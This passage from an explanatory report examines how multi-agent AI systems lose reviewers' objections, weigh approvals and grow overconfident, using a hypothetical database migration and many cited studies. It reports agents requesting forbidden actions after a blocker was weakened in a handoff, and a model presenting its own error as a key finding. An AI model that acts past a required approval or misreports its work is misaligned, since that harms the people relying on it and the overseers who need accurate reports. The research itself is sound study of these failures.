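
Garg had already accepted one unhelpful suggestion from the lead agent, which proposed checking on four subagents while they were running. The check brought tens of thousands of tokens of raw transcript into the lead agent's context, and a second check did the same. This is one engineer's experience, but it shows how easily a person can agree to a small request without asking what it involves.

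A careless approval and a careful one look the same to an agent, because its context records the approval but not whether the user read the plan. If a user reads half of the plans they receive, spots the problem in 60% of the flawed ones they read, and approves everything else, they will approve 70% of flawed plans.

Thanks are even weaker evidence. People tend to write "thanks, looks great" when the work arrives, before they have used it. If a customer complains about missing records a week later, the user may well raise it with a colleague or in a new session, so the original session ends on a compliment. Other dissatisfied users will leave without saying anything, which adds no text to the agent's context. The messages an agent receives therefore probably make its users seem more satisfied than they are, even though nobody meant to mislead it. This is also an inference from how people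 use such tools.

### How summaries keep the conclusion and lose the doubt

Even a clear objection may be lost before it reaches the deciding agent. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss most directly. Each of its tasks contains a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids some action for now. In one task, a company wants to send a vendor a summary containing non-public information, but the security review has not approved it.

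One agent reads the full record and flags the missing approval. Another writes a handoff for a final agent, which acts on it without seeing the full policy. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it a formality that should not delay the work, and the final agent asked to send the summary.

A complete blocker has four parts: the instruction to stop, the condition that someone must meet, who can meet it, and what to do in the meantime. Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff lost parts that the next agent needed or turned the requirement into advice. They ran 1,296 episodes on six model configurations. The first agent had spotted the problem in every episode, so any loss happened after that.

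| Type of handoff | Blocker weakened | Forbidden action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarising in a format with a place for each part | 27.8% | 0% |
| Missing approval left to a later agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Blocker folded into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
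| Claims that everyone agrees | 35.0% | 25.0% |

Several rounds of summarising damaged almost every blocker, but leaving the approval to a later agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions as summarising did. Perhaps a note that someone will handle the approval later gives the final agent a reason to go ahead, while a vague summary does not.

The researchers also restored all four parts in 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. Requests for forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0%. The final agents would have stopped if the handoff had contained an instruction to stop, so the fault lay in the text they received.

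These percentages don't describe ordinary use. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers designed most of the handoffs to put pressure on the blocker. They also told the final agent to trust the handoff and not to let a mere caveat stop it. But the same kind of loss could easily occur in the migration. "Do not delete the old database until someone has restored a backup" might become "approved, backup test recommended". The summary would still mention backups, so a quick check for missing topics would miss the change.

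Compaction, the summarising of a long session, seems to lose similar material. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction of real sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In a test with three rules, about one was missing on average after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. An agent can reopen a file to see what it was building, but it can't do this for a rule that appeared only in the conversation. A reviewer's reservation often appears only there too, so it is probably at similar risk, though the study counted instructions, not objections.

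A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that after an agent's history is compacted into a summary, the agent cannot tell which entries record events and which are the summariser's inferences. The researchers traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Since they traced only failures, this doesn't show how often summaries mislead agents.

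Agents can still do better with summaries than without them. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), compaction raised a mid-sized model's success rate on long coding sessions by 12.3 percentage points, mainly by leaving it more room to reason. Garg sees the main purpose of subagents as keeping clutter, including failed approaches, away from the lead agent. That is usually sensible, but a failed approach can be the best evidence against a plan. If a reviewer tried to restore a backup and couldn't, the lead agent won't learn of that objection from a report that omits failed attempts.

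Some designs leave room for evidence of objections. In *RobotUse* (2026), a system for controlling robots, subagents report unresolved issues along with the outcome. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that summarising an earlier summary loses more information, and proposes that the software keep every message and give the agent a tool to look things up in the full record. The agent would still have to decide to use it, and an agent that reads "all five reviewers approved" in its context has little reason to open the individual reviews.

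## What agreement and silence do to an agent's confidence

A deciding agent that reads "all five reviewers approved" should become more confident in its migration plan. One can calculate the right increase for any given set of reviewers, but experiments suggest that models often get it wrong.

### What five approvals are worth

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds:

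new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the evidence if the plan is sound, divided by its probability if the plan is flawed. Suppose 70% of the agent's plans of this kind are sound, so it starts with odds of 7 to 3. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

A candid reviewer objects to 80% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. It therefore stays silent on 90% of sound plans and 20% of flawed ones, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. One silence raises the probability that the plan is sound from 70% to 91%. If five candid reviewers judge independently and all stay silent, their ratios multiply to about 1,845, and the probability rises from 70% to 99.98%.

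A deferential reviewer objects to only 20% of flawed plans and 2% of sound ones. Its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.8 = 1.225, which is very little evidence that a plan is sound. Silence from five such reviewers, if they are independent, raises the probability that the plan is sound to about 87%. If the five always answer alike, perhaps because they run on the same model and read the same message, the last four reviews add nothing to the first, and the probability is only about 74%.

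| Reviewers, none of whom objects | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the plan is sound |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | 1 | 70% |
| One candid reviewer | 4.5 | 91% |
| Five candid, independent | 1,845 | 99.98% |
| Five deferential, independent | 2.76 | 87% |
| Five deferential, always alike | 1.225 | 74% |

An agent that mistakes deferential reviewers for candid ones will put the chance of a flaw at 0.02%, when it is 13% if the reviewers answer independently and 26% if they always give the same answer. It will also request too few reviews. Two candid reviewers are enough to raise the chance that the plan is sound above 95%, but it takes eleven deferential reviewers who answer independently, and no number is enough if they always give the same answer.

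Usually the agent won't know which kind of reviewer it has. If it thinks the five are equally likely to be all candid or all deferential, and independent either way, their silence justifies a probability of about 91% that the plan is sound, no more than the silence of one reviewer known to be candid would justify. Their silence also raises the probability that they are deferential from 50% to 64%, because five candid reviewers would raise at least one objection to a sound plan 41% of the time, and five deferential ones only 10% of the time.

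Deferential reviewers object less often than candid ones, but their objections are no weaker as evidence that a plan is flawed. A deferential reviewer is ten times as likely to object to a flawed plan as to a sound one (0.2 / 0.02). For a candid reviewer, the ratio is eight (0.8 / 0.1). A single objection therefore lowers the probability that the plan is sound from 70% to 19% if the reviewer is deferential, and to 23% if the reviewer is candid. The small difference comes from the figures chosen. If deference made all objections rarer by the same factor, both ratios would be eight.

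The contrast is sharper when four reviewers approve and one objects. If they are candid and independent, the four approvals outweigh the objection, and the plan is still 99% likely to be sound. If they are deferential, the probability is only 34%. An agent that goes by the majority would proceed in both cases. (This treats each review as a bare vote. If the objection is that nobody has tested the backups, the agent can simply find out whether that is true.)

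Praise has a likelihood ratio too. If a reviewer calls sound and flawed plans "exceptionally thorough" equally often, the ratio is 1, and the agent should ignore the compliment. A model's praise seems more trustworthy on some subjects than on others. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often four models praised a user's answer more than it deserved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, but in 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. On moral reasoning, the figure was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

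A reviewer can check some parts of a migration plan against facts, but other parts call for judgment, such as whether a week is long enough to keep the old database. Praise for the judgment calls is probably less informative. Most of the excessive praise was also for the answer itself rather than the user's intelligence or effort, so it could easily be mistaken for an assessment of the work.

### How a model weighs advice against its own answer

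Kumaran and colleagues compared models with an ideal observer, a calculation that applies Bayes' rule exactly. In the first of two turns, a model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak in Thailand. In the second, it received advice presented as coming from another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could choose what it advised.

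They varied three things. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%, in steps of ten points. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". This made 36 conditions (3 × 6 × 2). Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right.

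Replacing the answer with "xx" completely hid the model's first choice, which is impossible with people because they remember what they chose. Any difference in the model's responses to the two versions of the prompt must therefore come from whether the answer was visible.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its mind on 32.5% of questions when its first answer was hidden and on 13.1% when it was visible. When it could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed its mind. Seeing its answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer gave it no new information about the city.

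When its first answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to advice that contradicted that answer but responded to agreement about as much as it should have. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's after disagreement and 1.095 times as far after agreement.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the answer is right should fall from 4 to 4 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.7, which is a confidence of 63%, so the model should keep its answer. If its confidence falls 2.58 times as far as it should, it drops to about 37% and the model switches. If the same adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 90%, and a rise 1.095 times as large takes it to 91%.

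Gemma even gave weight to advice it had been told was worthless. An adviser with 50% accuracy provides no information, yet when one disagreed, Gemma switched answers more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. With a 70% accurate adviser, the threshold was 96%, although someone who is 95% sure should still be 89% sure after such an adviser disagrees.

Larger models showed the same two tendencies, though in different proportions. The table shows each model's final confidence in its first answer minus the ideal observer's, in percentage points. Positive figures mean overconfidence and negative figures mean underconfidence.

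| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0 | −8 | −15 |
| None | Visible | +21 | +14 | +14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +5 | +3 | −2 |
| Agrees | Visible | +9 | +7 | +5 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −30 | −34 | −31 |
| Disagrees | Visible | +9 | +1 | −25 |

The last row shows how much the models differ. In the two Gemma models, the boost in confidence from seeing their own answer roughly cancelled their overreaction to disagreement, so their final confidence was about right. Seeing its own answer did little to stop GPT-4o from switching. When an adviser disagreed, it switched on 87.9% of questions with its answer hidden and 83.8% with its answer visible.

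OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved more like Gemma. When faced with disagreement, it changed its answer on 81.8% of questions if that answer was hidden and on 36.2% if it was visible. The researchers couldn't measure its confidence because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities. All these models are now well out of date, and the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current ones.

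### Why the effect of agreement is hard to measure

A deciding agent that reads five approvals can usually also see its own plan. In the closest experimental condition, Gemma saw its first answer and advice that agreed with it. Its confidence was already above 90% on most of these questions, so agreement had little room to raise it (a ceiling effect). The estimated effect of agreeing advice was 0.17 with the first answer hidden and 0.01 with it visible.

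That small figure isn't evidence that agreement is harmless once a model has committed to an answer, because a model that is 97% confident can gain at most three percentage points, however easily it is swayed. Kumaran and colleagues therefore leave open whether a visible answer makes a model give agreement too much weight.

Those last few percentage points can matter a great deal. An agent that goes from 97% to 99.7% confidence has cut its estimated chance of failure from 1 in 33 to 1 in 333. If it would delete the old database at 99% but not at 97%, the customer records may be lost because of a rise that looks negligible as a percentage. A better test would use harder questions, on which models start out less sure, or would measure confidence as odds, which have no upper limit.

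### Why seeing its own answer makes a model surer

Kumaran and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that the model copies the displayed answer regardless of the question. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes secretly swapped its first answer for the wrong one. The model abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it had been swapped, compared with 8.8% when it was the model's real answer. The question evidently still influenced its response, although it left about a quarter of these obvious errors uncorrected.

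Another possibility is that models give more weight to anything written in the context than to what they learned in training. To check this, the researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the context too. The model still changed its answer about half as often when its first answer was shown (17.2% of questions) as when it was hidden (33.2%).

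The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The answering model then changed the first answer on 33.2% of questions when that answer was visible and on 31.3% when it was hidden, which is no real difference. So the boost seems to come from the model taking the answer to be its own.

For the migration, this suggests that the deciding agent's own record may inflate its confidence more than praise does. This is an inference, since the experiment involved no plans or compliments. But the agent's context contains the plan it wrote, its reasons for each step and perhaps several messages explaining the plan to reviewers, all marked as its own. If it behaves like Gemma, it is overconfident before the first review arrives, and five approvals make it more so. Hiding the earlier answer, where practical, might help more than deleting the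 compliments.

The overreaction to disagreement also suggests that an agent may lose more from filtered feedback than a human boss would. Powerful people in See and colleagues' experiments gave advice too little weight even when they heard it, so some objections kept from a boss would have had little effect anyway.

The same sensitivity would lead to bad decisions even if every objection got through. Five candid reviewers will raise at least one mistaken objection to a sound plan 41% of the time. An agent that overreacts to each mistaken objection will abandon many good plans or revise them for the worse. Restoring lost objections would therefore give the agent better evidence, but wouldn't ensure that its confidence matched that evidence.

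The experiment also differs from the example in that its fictitious adviser gave only an answer and an accuracy figure. A reviewer's objection usually comes with an argument, which the agent can examine and may find weak. The agent also doesn't know how accurate reviewers are, so it has to guess how much their views are worth.

### Confidence that rises under attack

Opposition doesn't always make models less sure. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, paired ten models in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it privately bet a number from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so if both were well calibrated, their bets would average about 50 throughout.

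The debaters' average confidence rose from 72.9 after the opening speeches to 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. One side may have good reason to grow more confident during a debate, but then the other side should grow less confident.

To test whether the models were assuming that their opponents were weaker, Prasad and Nguyen had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. The average bet still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. In another version, they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. The average bet started at 50.0 but reached 57.1 by the end.

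The order of events might explain some of this. Each model bet just after writing a speech and before reading its opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always seen one more speech from its own side than from the other. But this imbalance was proportionally greatest at the start, when the model had seen only its own opening. By the end, it had seen three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's. If the imbalance were the whole cause, confidence should have fallen during the debate.

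These results seem to conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, whose models were too easily swayed by disagreement. One possible reason is that an adviser with a known accuracy and no stake in the question is more persuasive than an opponent whose job is to disagree. Another is that a model may be harder to sway when it has written more in its own support. In the city experiment, the model had answered with a single letter, while a debater had written several pages of argument. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

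A deciding agent is somewhere between the two. Nobody assigns it a side, but it chooses a plan, writes out the case for it and then defends that case in its messages to subagents. If a debater stays confident because of the long record of its own arguments, an agent deep in a large project would be harder to persuade than one that has just made a quick choice. The agent might also dismiss an objection more easily if it sees the reviewer as an opponent, such as an official devil's advocate, rather than as an adviser.

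Human debaters show some of the same overconfidence. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, although individual estimates varied far more than the models' did. The models' task also encouraged confidence, because a debater has to argue one side whatever the evidence. And the models were estimating their chance of winning, which is different from their chance of being right. The ten models date from early 2025 or before, and the larger ones and those trained to reason were no less overconfident than the others.

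### Does any extra text raise confidence?

The debate results may only show that models become more confident as a conversation gets longer, whatever it contains. If so, a string of empty approvals would raise an agent's confidence just by adding text.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this with guessing games. In one game, a model received hints about a city, for example that it lay inland in tropical Southeast Asia, and guessed the city after each one. The researchers measured its confidence in the guess before and after a new hint. They then went back and replaced that hint with a placebo, an exchange that lengthened the conversation but gave no information. In one placebo, the question was whether this was a valid hint, and the answer was yes.

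They tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families on two games, using five measures of confidence, which makes 40 comparisons. Real hints produced a statistically significant change in 27 of them and placebos in 18. Most of the significant changes after a placebo were decreases, so longer conversations did not generally make the models more confident.

The results depended on how the researchers measured confidence. In one method, they asked the model whether its guess was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". In the city game, a placebo raised this figure from 73.6% to 85.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52.0% to 66.6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. A real hint raised Llama's figure by only 9.7 points, compared with 11.8 for the placebo. The placebo made no significant difference for the other two models, and in a game of twenty questions it lowered the figure on average.

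Another method measured confidence by asking whether the hints so far were enough to show that the guess was the only correct answer. With this method, the placebo usually lowered confidence. For Llama 3.1 70B, confidence fell from 14.3% to 3.0%, as though the model had detected that the answer to its question was uninformative.

A reviewer's "looks good to me" lengthens the deciding agent's context but may contain no information about the databases, which makes it a little like a placebo hint. If the city-game results carry over, such a message could make an agent more confident if it is judging whether its plan is right, and less confident if it is judging whether it has seen enough to rule out data loss. This is a guess based on small, older models playing games, and an approval differs from a placebo hint because it expresses a view of the model's answer.

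The format of evidence can also change a model's confidence. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the same hints in a short summary instead of a conversation, accuracy stayed about the same but confidence shifted. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence rose from 80.6% to 87.7%, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.3% to 72.8%. A deciding agent normally reads summaries of its subagents' work, so its confidence may depend partly on how those summaries are written, even when they leave nothing out.

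Stated confidence was already a poor guide to accuracy. In the game of twenty questions, Llama 3.1 70B was right about a third of the time, and its stated confidence was off by about 60 percentage points on average. People need a record of an agent's past results before they can rely on its report that it is "95% sure" of a migration plan.

### Friendly users and praise

Agreeable users could make a model more stubborn by encouraging it to trust itself, or more pliable by encouraging it to go along with them. The little evidence available suggests they make it more pliable.

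In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) challenged a model eight times in a row after it had answered a question correctly. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to insults, appeals to expertise and claims that most people disagreed. One was a false agreement, in which the user claimed to agree completely but named a wrong answer as the agreed one.

The researchers ran this test on GPT-4o with three standing instructions: the default, one that set up a friendly interaction, and one that set up a hostile interaction. Over the eight challenges, the model was right about 71% of the time in both the default and hostile versions. In the friendly version, it was right only 64% of the time, and its confidence swung more from one message to the next.

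So a friendly setting made this model worse at defending correct answers. That would be a different harm from a flattered ruler's refusal to listen. An agent with agreeable users might be too easily talked out of a sound plan by the first person who questions it. But the researchers tested one model and changed only its instructions. The messages that followed were challenges in every version, so the experiment can't show what happens when the messages themselves are friendly.

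*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) also studies conversations in which the user pushes back. It found that this adversarial feedback can mislead models and make their calibration worse over several turns. It did not look at users who agree with everything.

None of these researchers praised a model's work and then measured the model's confidence in it. The closest evidence comes from the city experiment, where agreeing advice moved confidence by about the right amount when the model couldn't see its first answer. But that advice was only an answer with an accuracy figure and contained no praise. To isolate the effect of praise, an experimenter could give an agent five plainly worded approvals and then, in a fresh session, the same five approvals with compliments added. Any difference in confidence would come from the compliments, provided they gave no hint about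 the quality of the plan.

### When models judge their own work

A model can also give its own essay or plan a higher mark than an equally good one by another writer, which researchers call self-preference. In the city experiment, the model stuck to an earlier choice, but self-preference can occur even when the model has never chosen between the two works before.

An early study, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, measured this by asking GPT-4 and two weaker models to score summaries of articles from one to five. For each summary, the researchers averaged the five possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0, the rival's share was 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. An even-handed judge would give two equal summaries a share of 0.5 each. GPT-4 was also much better than the other two models at recognising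 which summaries it had written.

An agent that rates its own work highly may be biased, or its work may really be better, so showing bias requires an independent judgment of quality. The research group Epoch AI made such a judgment when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard the group expects of its employees, so a model that gave its own output full marks would have been wrong.

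More capable models don't seem to be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can increase it. This finding is more relevant to current agents than the results of the city and debate experiments, which researchers have not yet repeated on the newest models.

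Another test by Epoch AI shows how trust in one's own work can affect a research project. In an earlier round of the staff tasks, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, even though its own results contained evidence of the mistake. This is a single case, and the model may just have missed the error, as a careless person might.

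The other test measured whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved at most 15% of that method's gains, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), whose short answer is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Overclaiming differs from overconfidence, but it has a similar effect on anyone deciding whether to act on an agent's report.

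Nobody flattered the agents in these tests or hid objections from them, so the tests show how much an agent can overrate its work on its own. An experiment on filtered feedback therefore needs a comparison group that gets no reviews. If an agent is 15 points overconfident after five approvals and 12 points overconfident with no reviews, the approvals account for only three of the points.

Self-preference could also weaken the reviews themselves. The five reviewers in the migration probably run on the same model as the deciding agent, so its plan may read to them like their own work. Suppose they are not deferential, but liking the plan halves their rate of objection, to 40% for flawed plans and 5% for sound ones. The likelihood ratio of one silence then falls from 4.5 to about 1.6. The reports would look the same, but five independent silences would justify only a 96% probability that the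 plan is sound, instead of 99.98%, which raises the chance of a flaw from 1 in 4,300 to about 1 in 25.

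## Whether beliefs and conduct shift as an agreeable context grows

Text that builds up during a task can change what a model says it believes and how it acts. Researchers have shown this mostly with arguments and books, and much less with text that agrees with the model. An agent that makes the decisions in a long migration project could therefore drift, but it is unclear whether compliant reviewers would be the cause.

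### Ask, expose, ask again

Geng and colleagues asked a model the same question before and after it took in more text. In between, the model debated another model, talked with a model that tried to persuade it, read a long document, or researched a topic on the web.

The debates and persuasion covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In one dilemma, a city had to decide whether artists could perform in a public square without permits for their loudspeakers and projections. The two models started on opposite sides. The reading and research tasks used 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control, and 14 political works, half conservative and half progressive.

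One test of conduct put the model at a simulated border checkpoint, where it used tools to approve or deny applicants. When it turned away an applicant without documents, a judge model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. This reading is debatable, since an officer who follows the rules may hold any view on immigration.

The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the models tested, four for debate and persuasion and six for reading and research.

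| Task | Stated beliefs that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 24.4% to 54.7% | 17.8% to 40.6% |
| Persuasion | 24.4% to 72.7% | 19.4% to 43.3% |
| Reading | 6.7% to 27.2% | 9.1% to 25.6% |
| Web research | 1.7% to 10.8% | 8.1% to 24.7% |

GPT-5 changed the most in debate, shifting 54.7% of its stated beliefs, and Grok 4 changed the most after reading, shifting 27.2%. Doing research changed stated beliefs less, possibly because the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries of what they found.

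In conversations of up to ten rounds, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing. If agents at work behave like this, someone who occasionally asks an agent for its views could miss a later change in its conduct.

Nobody in these tasks obeyed the models or approved their work, so the experiment shows that context can change a model's beliefs or conduct, but it doesn't show whether deference can.

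### How much of the change is chance?

A model can answer the same question differently even if it has read nothing new in between, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. If a model chooses one of two possible answers 90% of the time, two independent attempts will differ in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). So if 18% of answers change after the model reads something, the reading may have had no effect.

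Geng and colleagues only partly accounted for random variation. They ran each set of debates three times with different random seeds, which are starting points for the random choices. In the reading experiments, they tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero. It was, but random variation alone would also push it above zero, because a share cannot be negative. They do not report the most useful control, asking each question twice with no text in between.

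The models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100, which allows a rough check on whether the changed choices were more than ordinary variation. After reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, Grok 4 changed 51.0% of its choices, and its ratings moved by an average of 54.4 points, which chance is very unlikely to explain. After Karl Marx's *Capital*, it changed 27.5% of its choices, but its average rating moved by only 0.1 points. Many of those changed choices may have been ordinary variation, although real changes could also have cancelled out in the average.

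Stated beliefs moved towards the politics of the text, which is further evidence that reading had a real effect. Conservative works moved the models more, probably because the models already leaned progressive and had more room to move in the conservative direction.

Chance also makes the figures for conduct harder to interpret. After web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated beliefs and 9.9% of its actions. Research may have altered its conduct without altering its stated views, or its actions may vary more between attempts.

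*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful way to measure change. Its method checks that two samples of an unchanged model give the same reading within a known margin of error. When it finds no drift, it calculates how large a drift could have gone undetected. The drift in that study came from harmful training rather than context. Most of it disappeared from the model's answers when the model first reasoned for a few hundred tokens. If drift from context behaves the same way, a test that lets an agent reason first may miss a change that would show in its quicker decisions.

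### Does agreement matter, or only the amount of text?

A longer context alone does not seem to make models more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment that placed different material before a question and measured how often models agreed with the user when they should not have. A 32,000-token conversation about science and engineering slightly lowered this rate, while conversations that revealed a user's personality and views raised it. The largest increase, 6.97 percentage points, came from a one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before the question.

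Models also move towards the views of users who argue with them. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), simulated users argued for one side of an issue over five turns. In 44.0% of these conversations, the model's verdict did not match the user's side at the start but did at the end. The most common changes were from a neutral position to the user's.

Both experiments measured whether a model agrees with other people, but when a deciding agent is surrounded by obedient subagents, they agree with it. The only views it can move towards are those it has already stated, so its views might stay the same or become more extreme, and neither experiment shows which.

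Another of Geng and colleagues' results makes it more plausible that approval could shift a model without giving it new information. They replaced the sentences most relevant to each survey question with a redaction mark. On a subset of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90.0% of cases, both when the text was intact and when 200 sentences were redacted. For DeepSeek V3.1, the rate fell from 16.7% with the intact text to 6.7% with the redacted one.

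Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific facts about the topic. Another explanation is that a book still makes its author's opinions obvious with 200 sentences missing. But if framing does matter more, a long series of approving messages might change an agent's views even if they contain no facts about the databases.

A direct test would compare reviewers who approve the plan with reviewers who describe it neutrally at the same length, and repeat each condition several times to measure ordinary variation.

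### Agents that converge without flattery

Agents that talk only to one another tend to stay within a narrow range of ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic. They did this with five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

The researchers turned each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They measured the distance between two blocks as one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so embeddings that point in the same direction are at distance 0. The agents kept using new words, but what they said stayed close in meaning to where they had started, with an average distance of 0.192 between the first ten rounds and the last 500. In a separate comparison on matched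 topics, people on Reddit moved further from their starting point than the models did (0.507 compared with 0.367).

Sycophancy is an obvious possible cause, since agents that echo one another would soon run out of new ideas. Kong and colleagues tested this by activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it runs. They used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and 2,000 survey questions that each came with two answers. One answer matched the view implied by the question's context, and the other did not. They then calculated a direction inside the model:

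v = average of [h(question, matching answer) − h(question, non-matching answer)]

Here h is the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes an answer. The vector v therefore represents the typical difference in activations between when the model goes along with a view and when it doesn't. During the conversations, the researchers pushed the model's activations in the direction opposite to v.

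On 300 other questions, this reduced the model's preference for the matching answer from 1.529 to 0.632, measured as a difference in log-probability. A push twice as strong reduced it to 0.244 but made the model's writing erratic. The milder push also had side effects. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the steered model began its reply with "No", although it went on to call the sum a mathematical fact.

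The agents converged just as much after steering as before, so this kind of sycophancy was probably not the main cause of convergence in Llama 3 8B. It may still have contributed, because steering only weakened it, and going along with a survey question may differ from going along with another agent. The experiment also measured the range of meanings in a conversation rather than beliefs, and an agent could reverse its opinion while discussing the same subject throughout.

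Convergence did not require a second agent, since a single model's text levelled off in much the same way when it read only its own earlier output. Kong and colleagues suspect that models increasingly repeat whatever is already common in their context. In Llama 3 8B, they found components that look up an earlier sequence of words and make the same continuation more likely. That continuation was the model's top prediction in 61.1% of 759 such events.

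For the migration, this suggests that blunt reviewers might not be enough to keep the deciding agent open to other ideas. Its plan appears in its own notes, its messages to reviewers and their reports, and that repetition could keep the agent close to its original idea. Kong and colleagues also added unrelated text every 30 rounds, which shifted the conversation only briefly. A relevant objection might have a more lasting effect, but they did not test one.

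### When discussion makes answers worse

Agents that work on a task with a correct answer can also drift away from it. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, had three agents discuss problems for seven turns and vote on an answer after each turn. They called a decline in the quality of that answer "problem drift", and measured it by adding up the changes in its score:

change in a turn = score after this turn − score after the previous turn

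A discussion counted as having drifted if these changes had a negative sum. On knowledge and reasoning questions, 411 of 5,486 discussions got worse and 286 improved, while most stayed the same.

Eight experts then read 170 excerpts from discussions that had drifted by this measure. They found a lack of progress in 60, low-quality feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43. An excerpt could have more than one problem. In one example, an agent playing an English instructor made a logical error and the others accepted it without question.

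The 45 cases of poor feedback include too much criticism as well as too much agreement. Becker and colleagues stress overanalysis and excessive criticism. After the agents had settled on an answer, they often kept suggesting small changes that made it worse. The experts judged that 29 of the 170 excerpts showed no drift.

The agents in this study could see only one previous turn, so a long context cannot explain the decline. The result shows that discussion can go wrong quickly, and that agents can make a good answer worse by objecting too much as well as too little.

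### Do values drift too?

An opinion is a view on one issue, such as whether the artists should perform, while a value is a broader standard that affects many opinions, such as how much weight to give free expression or public order. Debate might change a model's opinion about the artists without changing how it weighs free expression against public order in general.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested values more directly. They gave models about 1,200 personas based on real participants in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The personas held about 4,000 conversations with partners from other cultures. After each conversation, the software saved a summary for the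 persona to use in later ones.

Only 2–7% of the personas drifted over repeated conversations. For more than half of the personas, the model never properly expressed the assigned values at all. Someone who looked only at the final conversations could easily have mistaken this failure for drift.

The low rate of drift is notable because each saved summary included an estimate of how the conversation had affected the persona's values. Before its next conversation, a persona could therefore read that its values had changed. But its partners had different backgrounds and often tried to win it over, so the study doesn't show how agreement affects values. The study also tested values the researchers had assigned, rather than the model's own.

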